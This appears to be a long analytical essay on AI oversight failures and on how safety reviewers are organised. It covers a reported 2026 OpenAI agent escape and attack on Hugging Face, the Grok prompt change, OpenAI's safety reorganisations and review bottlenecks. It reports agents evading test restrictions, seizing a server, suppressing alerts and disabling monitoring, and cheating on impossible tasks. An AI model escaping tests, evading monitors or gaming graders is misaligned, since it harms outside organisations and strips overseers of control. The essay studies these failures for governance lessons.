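After the Hugging Face attack, other developers disclosed their own incidents. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), reported that Anthropic's incidents dated back to April and that one model had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

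Someone misconfigured the test, so models that were supposed to attack practice targets could reach real ones. A person checking the setup beforehand could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about how models reason. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the agents worked to get around the restrictions.

A contractor ran some of these tests, so it is less clear who should have checked that they were isolated. The developer knows what its model can do and how hard it might try, while the contractor knows how the test network is connected. Each can reasonably assume, given what it knows, that the other has isolated the test. Once the test is running, a developer that hosts the model can read what the model writes but may not know that an address in the transcript belongs to a real company. The contractor can look up the address but may never see the transcript. A victim that traces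 the attack may find the contractor and has no reason to call the developer.

The developer should remain responsible for a test even when it pays a contractor to run it. The EU code lets the executives who own the risks delegate to their own managers, and a contractor is not one of them. The developer is also the only party that can withhold the model until it has seen proof that the test is isolated. A contract can require the contractor to check the network, but someone at the developer has to confirm that the check took place.

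Similar gaps can open when a company runs the tests itself. ExploitGym, a benchmark written by outside researchers, estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the way the task demands. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given these impossible tasks. The researchers did not include impossible tasks on purpose, since it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. But OpenAI gave such tasks to tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. The people who write a benchmark cannot know how another company will use it, so someone at that company has to check whether the tasks suit such a large and long test.

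### The unauthorised change to Grok

xAI's case involved no misbehaving agent. A developer gives its chatbot a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then started to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. Users saw this before xAI explained it.

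xAI said in a statement the next day that the change was unauthorised and violated its policies. The company required a second person to review changes to Grok's instructions, but whoever made this one had got around that review. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish the instructions, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock.

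So the rule existed and somebody had the job of enforcing it, but the system let an employee skip the step. xAI had already had a warning in February 2025, when users discovered an instruction for Grok to disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made that change without asking anyone. xAI reversed it, but three months later an employee could still change the instructions without approval.

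People noticed this change easily because the output was public and bizarre. A subtler change, such as one that made Grok slightly more favourable to certain companies, might have lasted for months. An unreviewed change to a training task might also last that long, since the public would never see it.

### Failures that recur

The most common weakness in these cases is that a problem falls between teams or companies and nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it. The contractor's tests raise this problem directly. At OpenAI, the evidence is its plan to specify which teams must help respond to a misbehaving model, and who may decide to pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. OpenAI explains that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of a safety or a security incident. This suggests that these duties were not clear enough in July, when security staff treated agents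 that were coordinating against the rules as a server fault. The Grok case is different because the reviewers had a clear job and the employee bypassed them.

The evidence is weaker than one might expect for the common view that oversight fails because nobody reads the alerts. OpenAI's staff read the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and investigated both, but nobody read the agents' reasoning at the time, and people could not have read all of it anyway. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI models that they considered unreliable. A shortage of reviewers therefore matters even when someone answers every alert. Alerts may also never arrive. Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

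People can also get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, they studied the damage, found an explanation and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm this. Over several years they came to accept damage that would have alarmed them at the start. Vaughan argued that hardly anyone broke a rule, and that people gradually came to approve something dangerous while following the procedures.

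xAI's two changes in three months resemble this a little, though two events are hardly a pattern. The Hugging Face case looks like a better match, with signs in May, June and early July and work continuing after each. OpenAI also describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation, and people stop being surprised by common problems. But Vaughan's engineers saw the damage again and again, and talked themselves into accepting it as a group. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the board in May, security responders saw it in June, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about it. People cannot get used to something they haven't heard of. Normalization may explain why the on-call staff were calm on 27 June, but the failure as a whole looks more like one of communication.

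The difference affects the remedy. If a group has grown used to a danger, it needs an outsider who hasn't. If the signs are scattered among groups, somebody has to collect them in one place. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal, which would do some of both. Companies would log all such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation.

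Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which dividing an organisation into specialised units hides information from the people at the top even when nobody wants to hide it. Each unit summarises what it knows for the level above and leaves out what it considers routine. The eight days between 27 June and 5 July are the clearest example in these cases. The responders knew about the board, but it probably seemed a minor detail of a closed alert. It would have been the most important fact available to anyone deciding whether to restart the test on 7 July. It is not public who approved that restart or what they had read.

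The Medicare case is the clearest example of slow disclosure. Anthropic's incidents also began in April and became public only at the end of July, but part of that delay may have been a monitoring failure, since a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. The Hugging Face attack is a poor example because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public the next day, although the signs from May and June came out only in August. OpenAI was also quick to report the flaw in the package server to its supplier on 6 July. Security teams have had a routine for reporting software flaws for decades, but they had no comparable routine for reporting that a model had tried to get out of its test. Without one, nothing is disclosed until somebody decides that it is necessary.

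### Where hindsight may mislead

The staff saw one odd event among many, without the hindsight that makes the path from the message board in May to the break-in in July look direct. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If so, most of those incidents did not end in anything like the attack on Hugging Face. METR has documented dozens more across the major companies. A rule that would have stopped the test on 27 June would also stop many tests that would have ended harmlessly, and nobody has published the figures needed to say how many. Such a rule may still be worth adopting, but the one alert that turned out to matter is not enough to justify it.

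Some of the signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The May observation was ambiguous, and a careful person could have recorded it and taken no further action. The decision of 27 June can be argued either way. The restart on 7 July is much harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents in this test had seized control of an internal server. OpenAI could have asked why the agents had done that, and whether they would try again, without foreseeing an attack on another company.

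The evidence also comes from interested parties. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI published its technical report, so the company had reason to prefer words like "hindsight", which suggest that the signs were hard to see at the time. California has reason to make every sign look obvious.

These cases are also not a fair sample of what goes wrong, because they were either disclosed or visible to the public. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and said so publicly, and Grok's users could see its replies. A company that never searches its old training runs will have nothing to disclose, and may look safer than one that does. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they have admitted would therefore put those that looked hardest at a disadvantage.

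## Should safety experts form one team or work inside the development teams?

News of the agents' message board, which one OpenAI team noticed in May 2026, did not reach the leaders who handled the outage in July. A company might gather its safety experts in one group, so that reports from every team arrive in the same place. Or it might place them in the development teams, where one of them could have seen the board early and known what it meant. Both approaches are sensible, but few people have this expertise, and an expert who works full time with one development team has no time to compare reports from twenty.

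### Three ways to place the experts

A central team is a group of safety specialists that serves the whole company and has its own head. Developers send it their plans, and it replies with questions, objections or approval. In-team reviewers are specialists who sit inside a development team, go to its meetings and often answer to its manager. In a mixed design, a central group writes the rules, and a specialist in each development team applies them and refers hard cases to the central group for a decision.

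Microsoft is the best-known example of the mixed design. Its Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes a standard for the whole company and reviews sensitive uses, such as a system that could affect someone's legal position or cause injury. Responsible AI Champions in the product groups help their colleagues follow the standard and tell the office about difficult cases. In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the others it was only part of the job, and an engineer with a product deadline will probably put the deadline first.

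Microsoft also had a team called Ethics and Society, which helped product groups turn the central principles into designs. Schiffer and Newton reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023) that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in late 2022, and that Microsoft then laid off the rest. Microsoft kept the central office. In a mixed design, the advisers nearest the products may be the easiest to cut, because regulators and journalists can see a policy office, but hardly anyone outside a product group notices when its advisers leave.

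Suppose a team wants to let its coding agents install software by themselves. An in-team reviewer hears this at a planning meeting, when the plan can still be changed in an afternoon. A central reviewer may hear it three weeks later, when the team has built the tool and resents being asked to rebuild it. But the central reviewer may remember that another team built a similar tool and its agents used it to leave each other messages, which the in-team reviewer has no particular reason to know.

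| | Central team | In-team reviewers | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Limited to what developers report | Strong | Strong in the teams, weaker at the centre |
| Early influence | Often late | From the first plans | From the first plans, if the specialist has time |
| Consistency | Easiest to achieve | Standards drift apart | Good if the centre checks how teams apply its rules |
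| Independence | Depends on whom the head answers to | Weak if the team's manager sets their pay | Depends on who sets the specialists' pay |
| Careers | Expert colleagues and senior posts | Often no expert above them to judge their work | Specialists can move between a team and the centre |
| View of the whole | Good for whatever reaches it | Poor | Good if specialists also report small oddities |

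Career prospects affect the other items in this list. A manager on a development team can easily see that an engineer made training faster, but may not be able to tell whether a risk assessment was any good, and will rarely promote someone for preventing a problem. A safety reviewer on that team who wants a promotion therefore has reason to shift towards development work. Specialists in a central team have colleagues who can judge their work, but they can lose touch with how the company trains its models, and an executive can dissolve their whole department with one decision.

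Where a safety expert sits and who sets the expert's pay are separate choices. An expert can sit with the developers while the head of a central team decides the expert's bonus and promotion. Much of the argument about "central" and "embedded" experts treats these two choices as one.

### What should a team handle by itself?

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano modelled when people should solve a problem themselves and when they should ask someone else. Workers in his model meet some problems often and others rarely. A worker who doesn't know the answer takes the problem to an expert, who has to spend time on it. Learning takes effort, so it would be wasteful to teach everybody an answer that each of them will need once in ten years. The most efficient arrangement is for workers to learn the common answers and for a few experts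 to learn the rare ones, because each expert can then use that knowledge on problems from many workers.

The number of workers one expert can serve depends on *s*, the share of problems that workers pass to the expert, and *h*, the time the expert spends on each request, as a fraction of a working day. If each worker meets one problem a day, *n* workers send *n* × *s* requests a day, which take the expert *n* × *s* × *h* days to answer. The expert has one day to answer them, so *n* can be at most 1/(*h* × *s*). If a request takes a tenth of a day and workers pass on a fifth of their problems, the expert can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. If they pass on two fifths, the expert can serve only 25.

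A company can use this to decide how much to teach its developers. If it has 1,000 developers, it needs 40 experts when *s* is 0.4 and 20 when *s* is 0.2. Teaching developers enough to halve *s* saves 20 experts, but all 1,000 developers have to take the course. That is probably worthwhile for a problem as common as a grader that rewards deleted tests, but probably not for a sign of scheming that appears once in a hundred training runs.

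Garicano also allows for several layers of experts, so the model can describe the mixed design. At *s* = 0.2, the 1,000 developers make 200 requests a day. Suppose reviewers in the teams settle three quarters of them and pass the other 50 to a central group. If each request takes a tenth of a day wherever it goes, the company needs 20 in-team reviewers and 5 central experts. That makes 25 people instead of 20, because two people have to look at every hard case. But only five of them need the rarest knowledge. And if the in-team reviewers already know the project and can answer in half the time, the company needs 10 of them, or 15 people in all. The mixed design is therefore cheaper if familiarity saves a lot of explaining, or if the deepest experts are nearly impossible to hire. (These are averages; queues need spare capacity on top.)

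### When should a team follow the others?

Garicano assumes that everybody wants the same thing. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek dropped that assumption in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008). They consider a company with two divisions, each run by a manager who alone knows the local conditions. Each manager's division does worse if its decision doesn't fit those conditions, and both divisions do worse if their decisions differ. If the best decision for division 1 is θ₁ and the division ends up with d₁ while the other has d₂, its loss is

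(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where δ measures how much coordination matters.

Suppose two teams must each decide what share of a monitor's flags a person must read. On its own, a coding team would do best with 10% and a biology team with 30%, but the two use the same staff and software, so a difference between their percentages causes problems for both. With δ at 0.25, total loss is smallest when the coding team chooses 15% and the biology team 25%. If each manager considers only their own team, they choose about 13% and 27%, which are too far apart because neither manager counts the problems their choice causes the other team.

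A head office could set both figures, but it would have to ask the managers what their conditions are. The coding manager expects it to raise his figure towards the biology team's, so he says that 5% would be plenty. The head office expects him to exaggerate and discounts what he says, so real information gets lost. The more coordination matters, the closer together the head office sets the figures, and the more the managers exaggerate. When the managers decide for themselves and talk only to each other, a greater need for coordination makes them exaggerate less, because each wants the other to know what he is really going to do. Leaving decisions to the managers can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important, provided they care enough about each other's results. When they care mostly about their own, and coordination matters a good deal, the head office does better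 despite its poor information.

Applied to safety, this suggests leaving a decision to the development team when the local facts are complicated and differences between teams do little harm. The team would then decide how to word a particular grader's instructions, but the centre would decide whether agents may reach the internet, since one permissive team can expose every system on the same network. The pressure to launch also makes development managers favour their own projects, which is a reason to centralise, but it makes their reports to the centre less candid. A central team that relies on forms filled in by developers can reduce this problem by placing its own people in the development teams.

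### Where safety review departs from the theory

Garicano's assumption that people know when they can't solve a problem fails most badly. It holds for a programmer whose code won't run, but an engineer whose grader rewards the model for deleting tests sees the scores going up and has no reason to ask anyone. OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar position on 27 June, when they let the hacking test continue. They believed they had the answer, so they saw no reason to refer the question to anyone else.

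This also makes the formula misleading. Suppose a fifth of problems need an expert but developers recognise only half of those. The share they refer to an expert falls to 0.1, so by the formula one expert can serve 100 developers instead of 50, even though one problem in ten goes into training unnoticed. A central team that hears little from a group of developers can't tell whether they are very good or are missing problems.

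Someone with the right knowledge therefore has to look at work that nobody has asked about. An in-team reviewer sees some of it just by working alongside the developers. A central team can inspect a sample, or require developers to submit every change of a certain kind. This checking takes expert time that Garicano's formula leaves out, because his experts work only on what people bring them.

Developers may also keep quiet about a problem they spot, because a safety expert may say no. In Garicano's model, workers who ask for help only get help. An unsolved problem in his model loses the company one worker's output for the day, but at OpenAI one ended with agents on another company's servers. A behaviour that is rare in one model may also be common in its successor, and the developers' training will then be out of date within months.

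The two-division model has a similar weakness, since a team may not know its own conditions. Its AI agents can be probing the network while its manager sincerely reports that all is well. The model also treats conditions in the two divisions as unrelated. When several teams use the same underlying AI model, a fault that one team sees is evidence about the others, so collecting reports in one place is more useful than the theory suggests. The theory also assumes that the head office considers the combined results of its divisions but not harm to outsiders, and a real chief executive may want a launch at least as much as the team does. Moving decisions to the centre makes them consistent, but whether they also become more cautious depends on who makes them.

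### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

Over two years, OpenAI repeatedly broke up separate safety teams and moved their members closer to research and development. This is the longest public record of a frontier company moving its safety experts, possibly because it changed its mind about where they belong.

The first was Superalignment, a team OpenAI formed in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research efforts (Fortune, 2024). Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman,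 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) had left by August. Some may have left because of the new structure, and others because of the disagreements that had already driven out their leaders.

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. It did so when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and other teams absorbed the members. A close colleague of his who left soon afterwards said the disbanding was one of her reasons.

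OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It disbanded the team in February 2026 (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). The team's seven employees moved elsewhere in the company and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said the members were doing similar work in their new posts, but could not say where those posts were (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam had left the company by August.

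OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made coordinating safety work harder than ever.

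News of this merger came out on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The merger can't explain why staff missed the signs in May and June, and it can't have been a response to the attack. It may have distracted people at a bad moment, but nobody has published evidence that it delayed the response. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Wired described a "messy reorganization" of the alignment teams while the escapes were coming to light.

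The disputed change is the last one, to the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and for hacking. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, moved to studying AI that improves itself.

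OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain as head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree, as Constantin points out, that different people are responsible for different subjects, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

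The disagreement matters because risks can combine. A model that is moderately good at hacking and moderately good at AI research might break out of a test and then interfere with the training of its successor, yet specialists in either area might not rate it as alarming. Constantin writes that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. According to OpenAI, Jain has that overview, but she also runs the rest of the safety systems organisation. The Safety Advisory Group could also compare risks across subjects, though it relies on reports that others write. Whether OpenAI lost anything in July depends on whether any of Jain's staff still have this comparison as their main job, and the company hasn't said.

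Adnkronos finds it hard to attribute the sequence of closures to coincidence, and it may be right. But the closed teams did quite different work. Superalignment did research, AGI Readiness gave policy advice and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission. Of the groups in this history, only Preparedness and the safety systems organisation regularly reviewed models. The number of closures is therefore much better evidence of the company's priorities than of how many people were checking its training runs.

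### The case for integration, and the case against

Chen defends the July merger by arguing that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly defended the Preparedness changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". If a company trains models more often and releases them sooner, a safety group that learns about each one late in development will have less time to change anything. From outside OpenAI, Apollo Research has objected to testing only finished models, which supports this part of OpenAI's case.

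Some support for integration predates the current dispute. After OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Developers who see reviewers as opponents will tell them as little as they can. According to the same article, critics had good reason for doubt, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman.

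Integration can also bring far more people into safety work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers onto securing its own systems, and that teams now had to work together "very tightly in a loop". No central safety team would ever have had that many engineers. The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not tested its own defences this way before the attack. Brockman replied in part that the models of a few months earlier would have found much less. That may be true, but he was describing what developers can do once their leaders have decided that something is urgent, and part of a reviewer's job is to tell leaders that something is urgent before they agree.

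The critics mostly worry about who the reviewers answer to. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article about the July merger, observes that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the executive in charge of research. If a safety specialist and a research lead disagree about stopping a training run, the people who settle it are also responsible for getting the model trained. Under the pattern in the EU's code of practice, OpenAI would need an executive other than Glaese or Chen to monitor how the company handles severe risks, because that person may not also run research.

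OpenAI's argument is mostly about when specialists get involved and how closely they work with developers, while the critics' argument is mostly about who decides the specialists' budget and promotions. A specialist could sit in every planning meeting and still report to someone outside research. OpenAI has not explained publicly why early involvement requires a common boss. The best reason is probably that one executive can settle a dispute over staff or computing power in a day, whereas a separate safety team has to compete for those resources, as Leike's did. But that executive can also settle every such dispute in favour of research, and people outside the two departments may never learn about it.

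Frequent reorganisation does harm whichever design it leads to. Staff learn over months whom to call about an odd result, and each reshuffle makes some of that knowledge useless. They may well catch more problems under a mediocre structure that everyone understands than under a better one that changes every six months. One former OpenAI employee complained in 2025 of being unable to tell what safety promises the company had made or who was working on them. CTech relays reports of frustration and burnout among staff in August 2026, and Axios lists the senior people who had recently left, including Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had in effect been running the Safety Advisory Group the year before.

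### NASA's safety staff and Boeing's certifiers

Older industries have tried both arrangements, and official investigators have described how they failed. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers did not obtain them.

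The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) found that safety staff attended the relevant meetings but went along with the analysis when they should have questioned it independently. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety work and could waive its own technical requirements. NASA had a central safety office at its headquarters, created after the loss of Challenger in 1986, but it had no direct authority over the programme's safety organisation. Neither the safety staff in the meetings nor those at headquarters could make the programme stop and investigate.

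The board called for an independent technical authority to take over the technical requirements and all waivers of them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Of these powers, deciding what counts as an anomaly is the most relevant to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's on-call staff in effect made that decision about the agents' network scanning on 27 June. There is no sign that they had to ask anyone else.

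An independent authority can still work alongside the teams it oversees. NASA later gave much of this role to engineers at its field centres, who work closely with the programmes but get their funding and formal authority from outside them. This is close to the mixed design, but the outside funding and authority are an important addition to Microsoft's version, in which a champion's ordinary manager is usually in the product group.

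Boeing's reviewers had ample local knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying aircraft. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these engineers and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing selected its own and they reported to Boeing managers. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

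*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when a flight-control system activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the regulator, the FAA, knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. They were close enough to see the problem early, which is the main advantage of an in-team reviewer, but this didn't help because the information stayed inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

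Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept these employees as reviewers but required the FAA to approve each one individually and prohibited their managers from interfering with their work. The FAA had little alternative to this system because it lacked the staff and detailed knowledge to certify every part of an aircraft itself.

Together the two cases suggest that who safety experts report to matters more than where they sit. But the cases are weaker evidence than they look, because investigators study accidents, not the thousands of occasions on which a manufacturer's employee caught a fault and got it fixed. Airliners became much safer during the decades in which regulators relied on such employees. NASA and the FAA also had written technical requirements, which AI companies mostly lack. The shuttle's specifications did not allow foam to hit it, so an independent authority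 could have refused to waive that requirement. AI companies seldom have an agreed limit on how often a model may cheat in training before somebody must stop the run, so an independent authority there would first have to write one.

### What would settle the question?

No controlled study has compared these designs at AI companies. Such a study would give similar development teams different kinds of reviewer and count what each kind missed. OpenAI's history can't replace one because in July 2026 alone the reporting line and the head of safety changed while the company was training models faster than before, so any later improvement or decline would have several possible causes. Comparing companies is also hard because they build different models and differ in how hard they look for incidents.

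A large developer could run a small trial of both arrangements itself, since many of its teams add training tasks all the time. For three months it could give a randomly chosen half of those teams an in-team reviewer and have the other half send their tasks to a central group. A few people who don't know which task came from where could then inspect a sample from each half and count the faults that got through. The company could also plant known faults beforehand to measure how many problems nobody recognised, the quantity missing from Garicano's formula. The trial would cost little compared with a training run. It would show which reviewers are better at finding ordinary mistakes but reveal almost nothing about independence, because in three months few of them would have to tell their own manager to delay a launch.

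## How many reviewers are needed, and when does review become the bottleneck?

Garicano's formula gives the largest number of developers one expert can serve, but serving that many leaves the expert no spare time. Requests don't arrive evenly, so one busy morning could leave a backlog that lasts for weeks. A company therefore needs more reviewers than the average workload implies, and queueing theory gives a rough idea of how many more.

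### Why delay rises sharply near full capacity

Take a team that can finish 10 reviews a day on average. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from submission to finished review, in days, is

1/(capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both numbers of reviews per day.

| Arrivals a day | Share of capacity in use | Mean time to finish | Mean number of unfinished reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
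| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

The backlog grows without limit if more than 10 reviews arrive a day. At 12 a day, it grows by an average of 2 a day and reaches about 60 reviews after 30 days, or six full days of work.

The delay rises so steeply because reviewers can't save spare time from a quiet day for a busy one. Suppose a team can review 10 submissions a day and five extra arrive at once. If it normally gets 5 a day, it clears the extra ones in about a day. If it normally gets 9.5, it reduces the backlog by only half a review a day, so it needs ten days, and another surge may well come before then.

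The formula assumes that submissions arrive at random, independently of each other and of the length of the queue. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). Finally, it assumes that the team works like a single reviewer who takes submissions in order, that nobody withdraws a submission, and that the average arrival rate and review time stay the same long enough for the queue to settle.

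Real teams don't meet these conditions, but changing them mostly alters the numbers, and delays still rise steeply. If every review took the same time, the mean time from submission to finished review at 9.5 arrivals would be about one day instead of two. If the team were ten people who each finish one review a day, every review would take about a day even in a quiet week, but the wait before anyone starts would still go from almost nothing at 5 arrivals to about 1.7 days at 9.5. Submissions that bunch together before a launch make the delays longer. If a manager tried to fill the idle time of reviewers who are busy 80% of the time by sending them 19% more submissions, that mean would quadruple in the simple model.

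When reviewers fall behind, work that needs their approval is delayed, and developers put pressure on them. Training that doesn't need approval continues before anyone has read the submission. Reviewers can also keep up by reading less carefully, in which case no queue forms.

### What happened when AI wrote most of the code

The best evidence on how reviewers respond comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main version. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI coding tools, and by the end of the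 study it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

Developers started using AI in different months. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after that month, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use did not change at that time. This method, staggered difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected the whole company, such as a holiday or the target itself. It can't remove every other influence, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

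Mean output among the 564 developers with at least three active months rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably caused only part of this. The main within-developer estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers received the extra pull requests whatever the cause. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

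| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The volume of pull requests at the company had tripled, so people were still reviewing more than twice as many as before. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

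The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet. The result is even less reassuring for AI training, because developers revert a change when something visibly breaks, and the only visible sign of a task that rewards cheating is better scores.

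Counting pull requests also understates the load, because the median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, even after adjustment for size. He et al. found no increase in the number of review rounds, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

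Studies of public code show a similar pattern in less detail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. For "fleet operators", contributors whose activity shows strong signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the tools can't explain all of the difference.

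*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests across the code-hosting site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing of the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people who had no ownership of the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. However, many public projects have nobody whose job is to review, so they are a poor guide to how an AI company handles code that affects training.

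### How much work AI companies now produce

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this overstates the real gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. But more code still means more work for reviewers, and Anthropic writes that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

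Anthropic connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only one part of it speeds up. If writing a change takes 80% of the total time and reviewing it takes 20%, making writing eight times faster cuts the total to 0.8/8 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the original, and review takes up two thirds of that. Even if writing took no time, the whole process would be only five times as fast unless review also changed. Each minute cut from review therefore speeds up the process by a larger proportion as models write faster.

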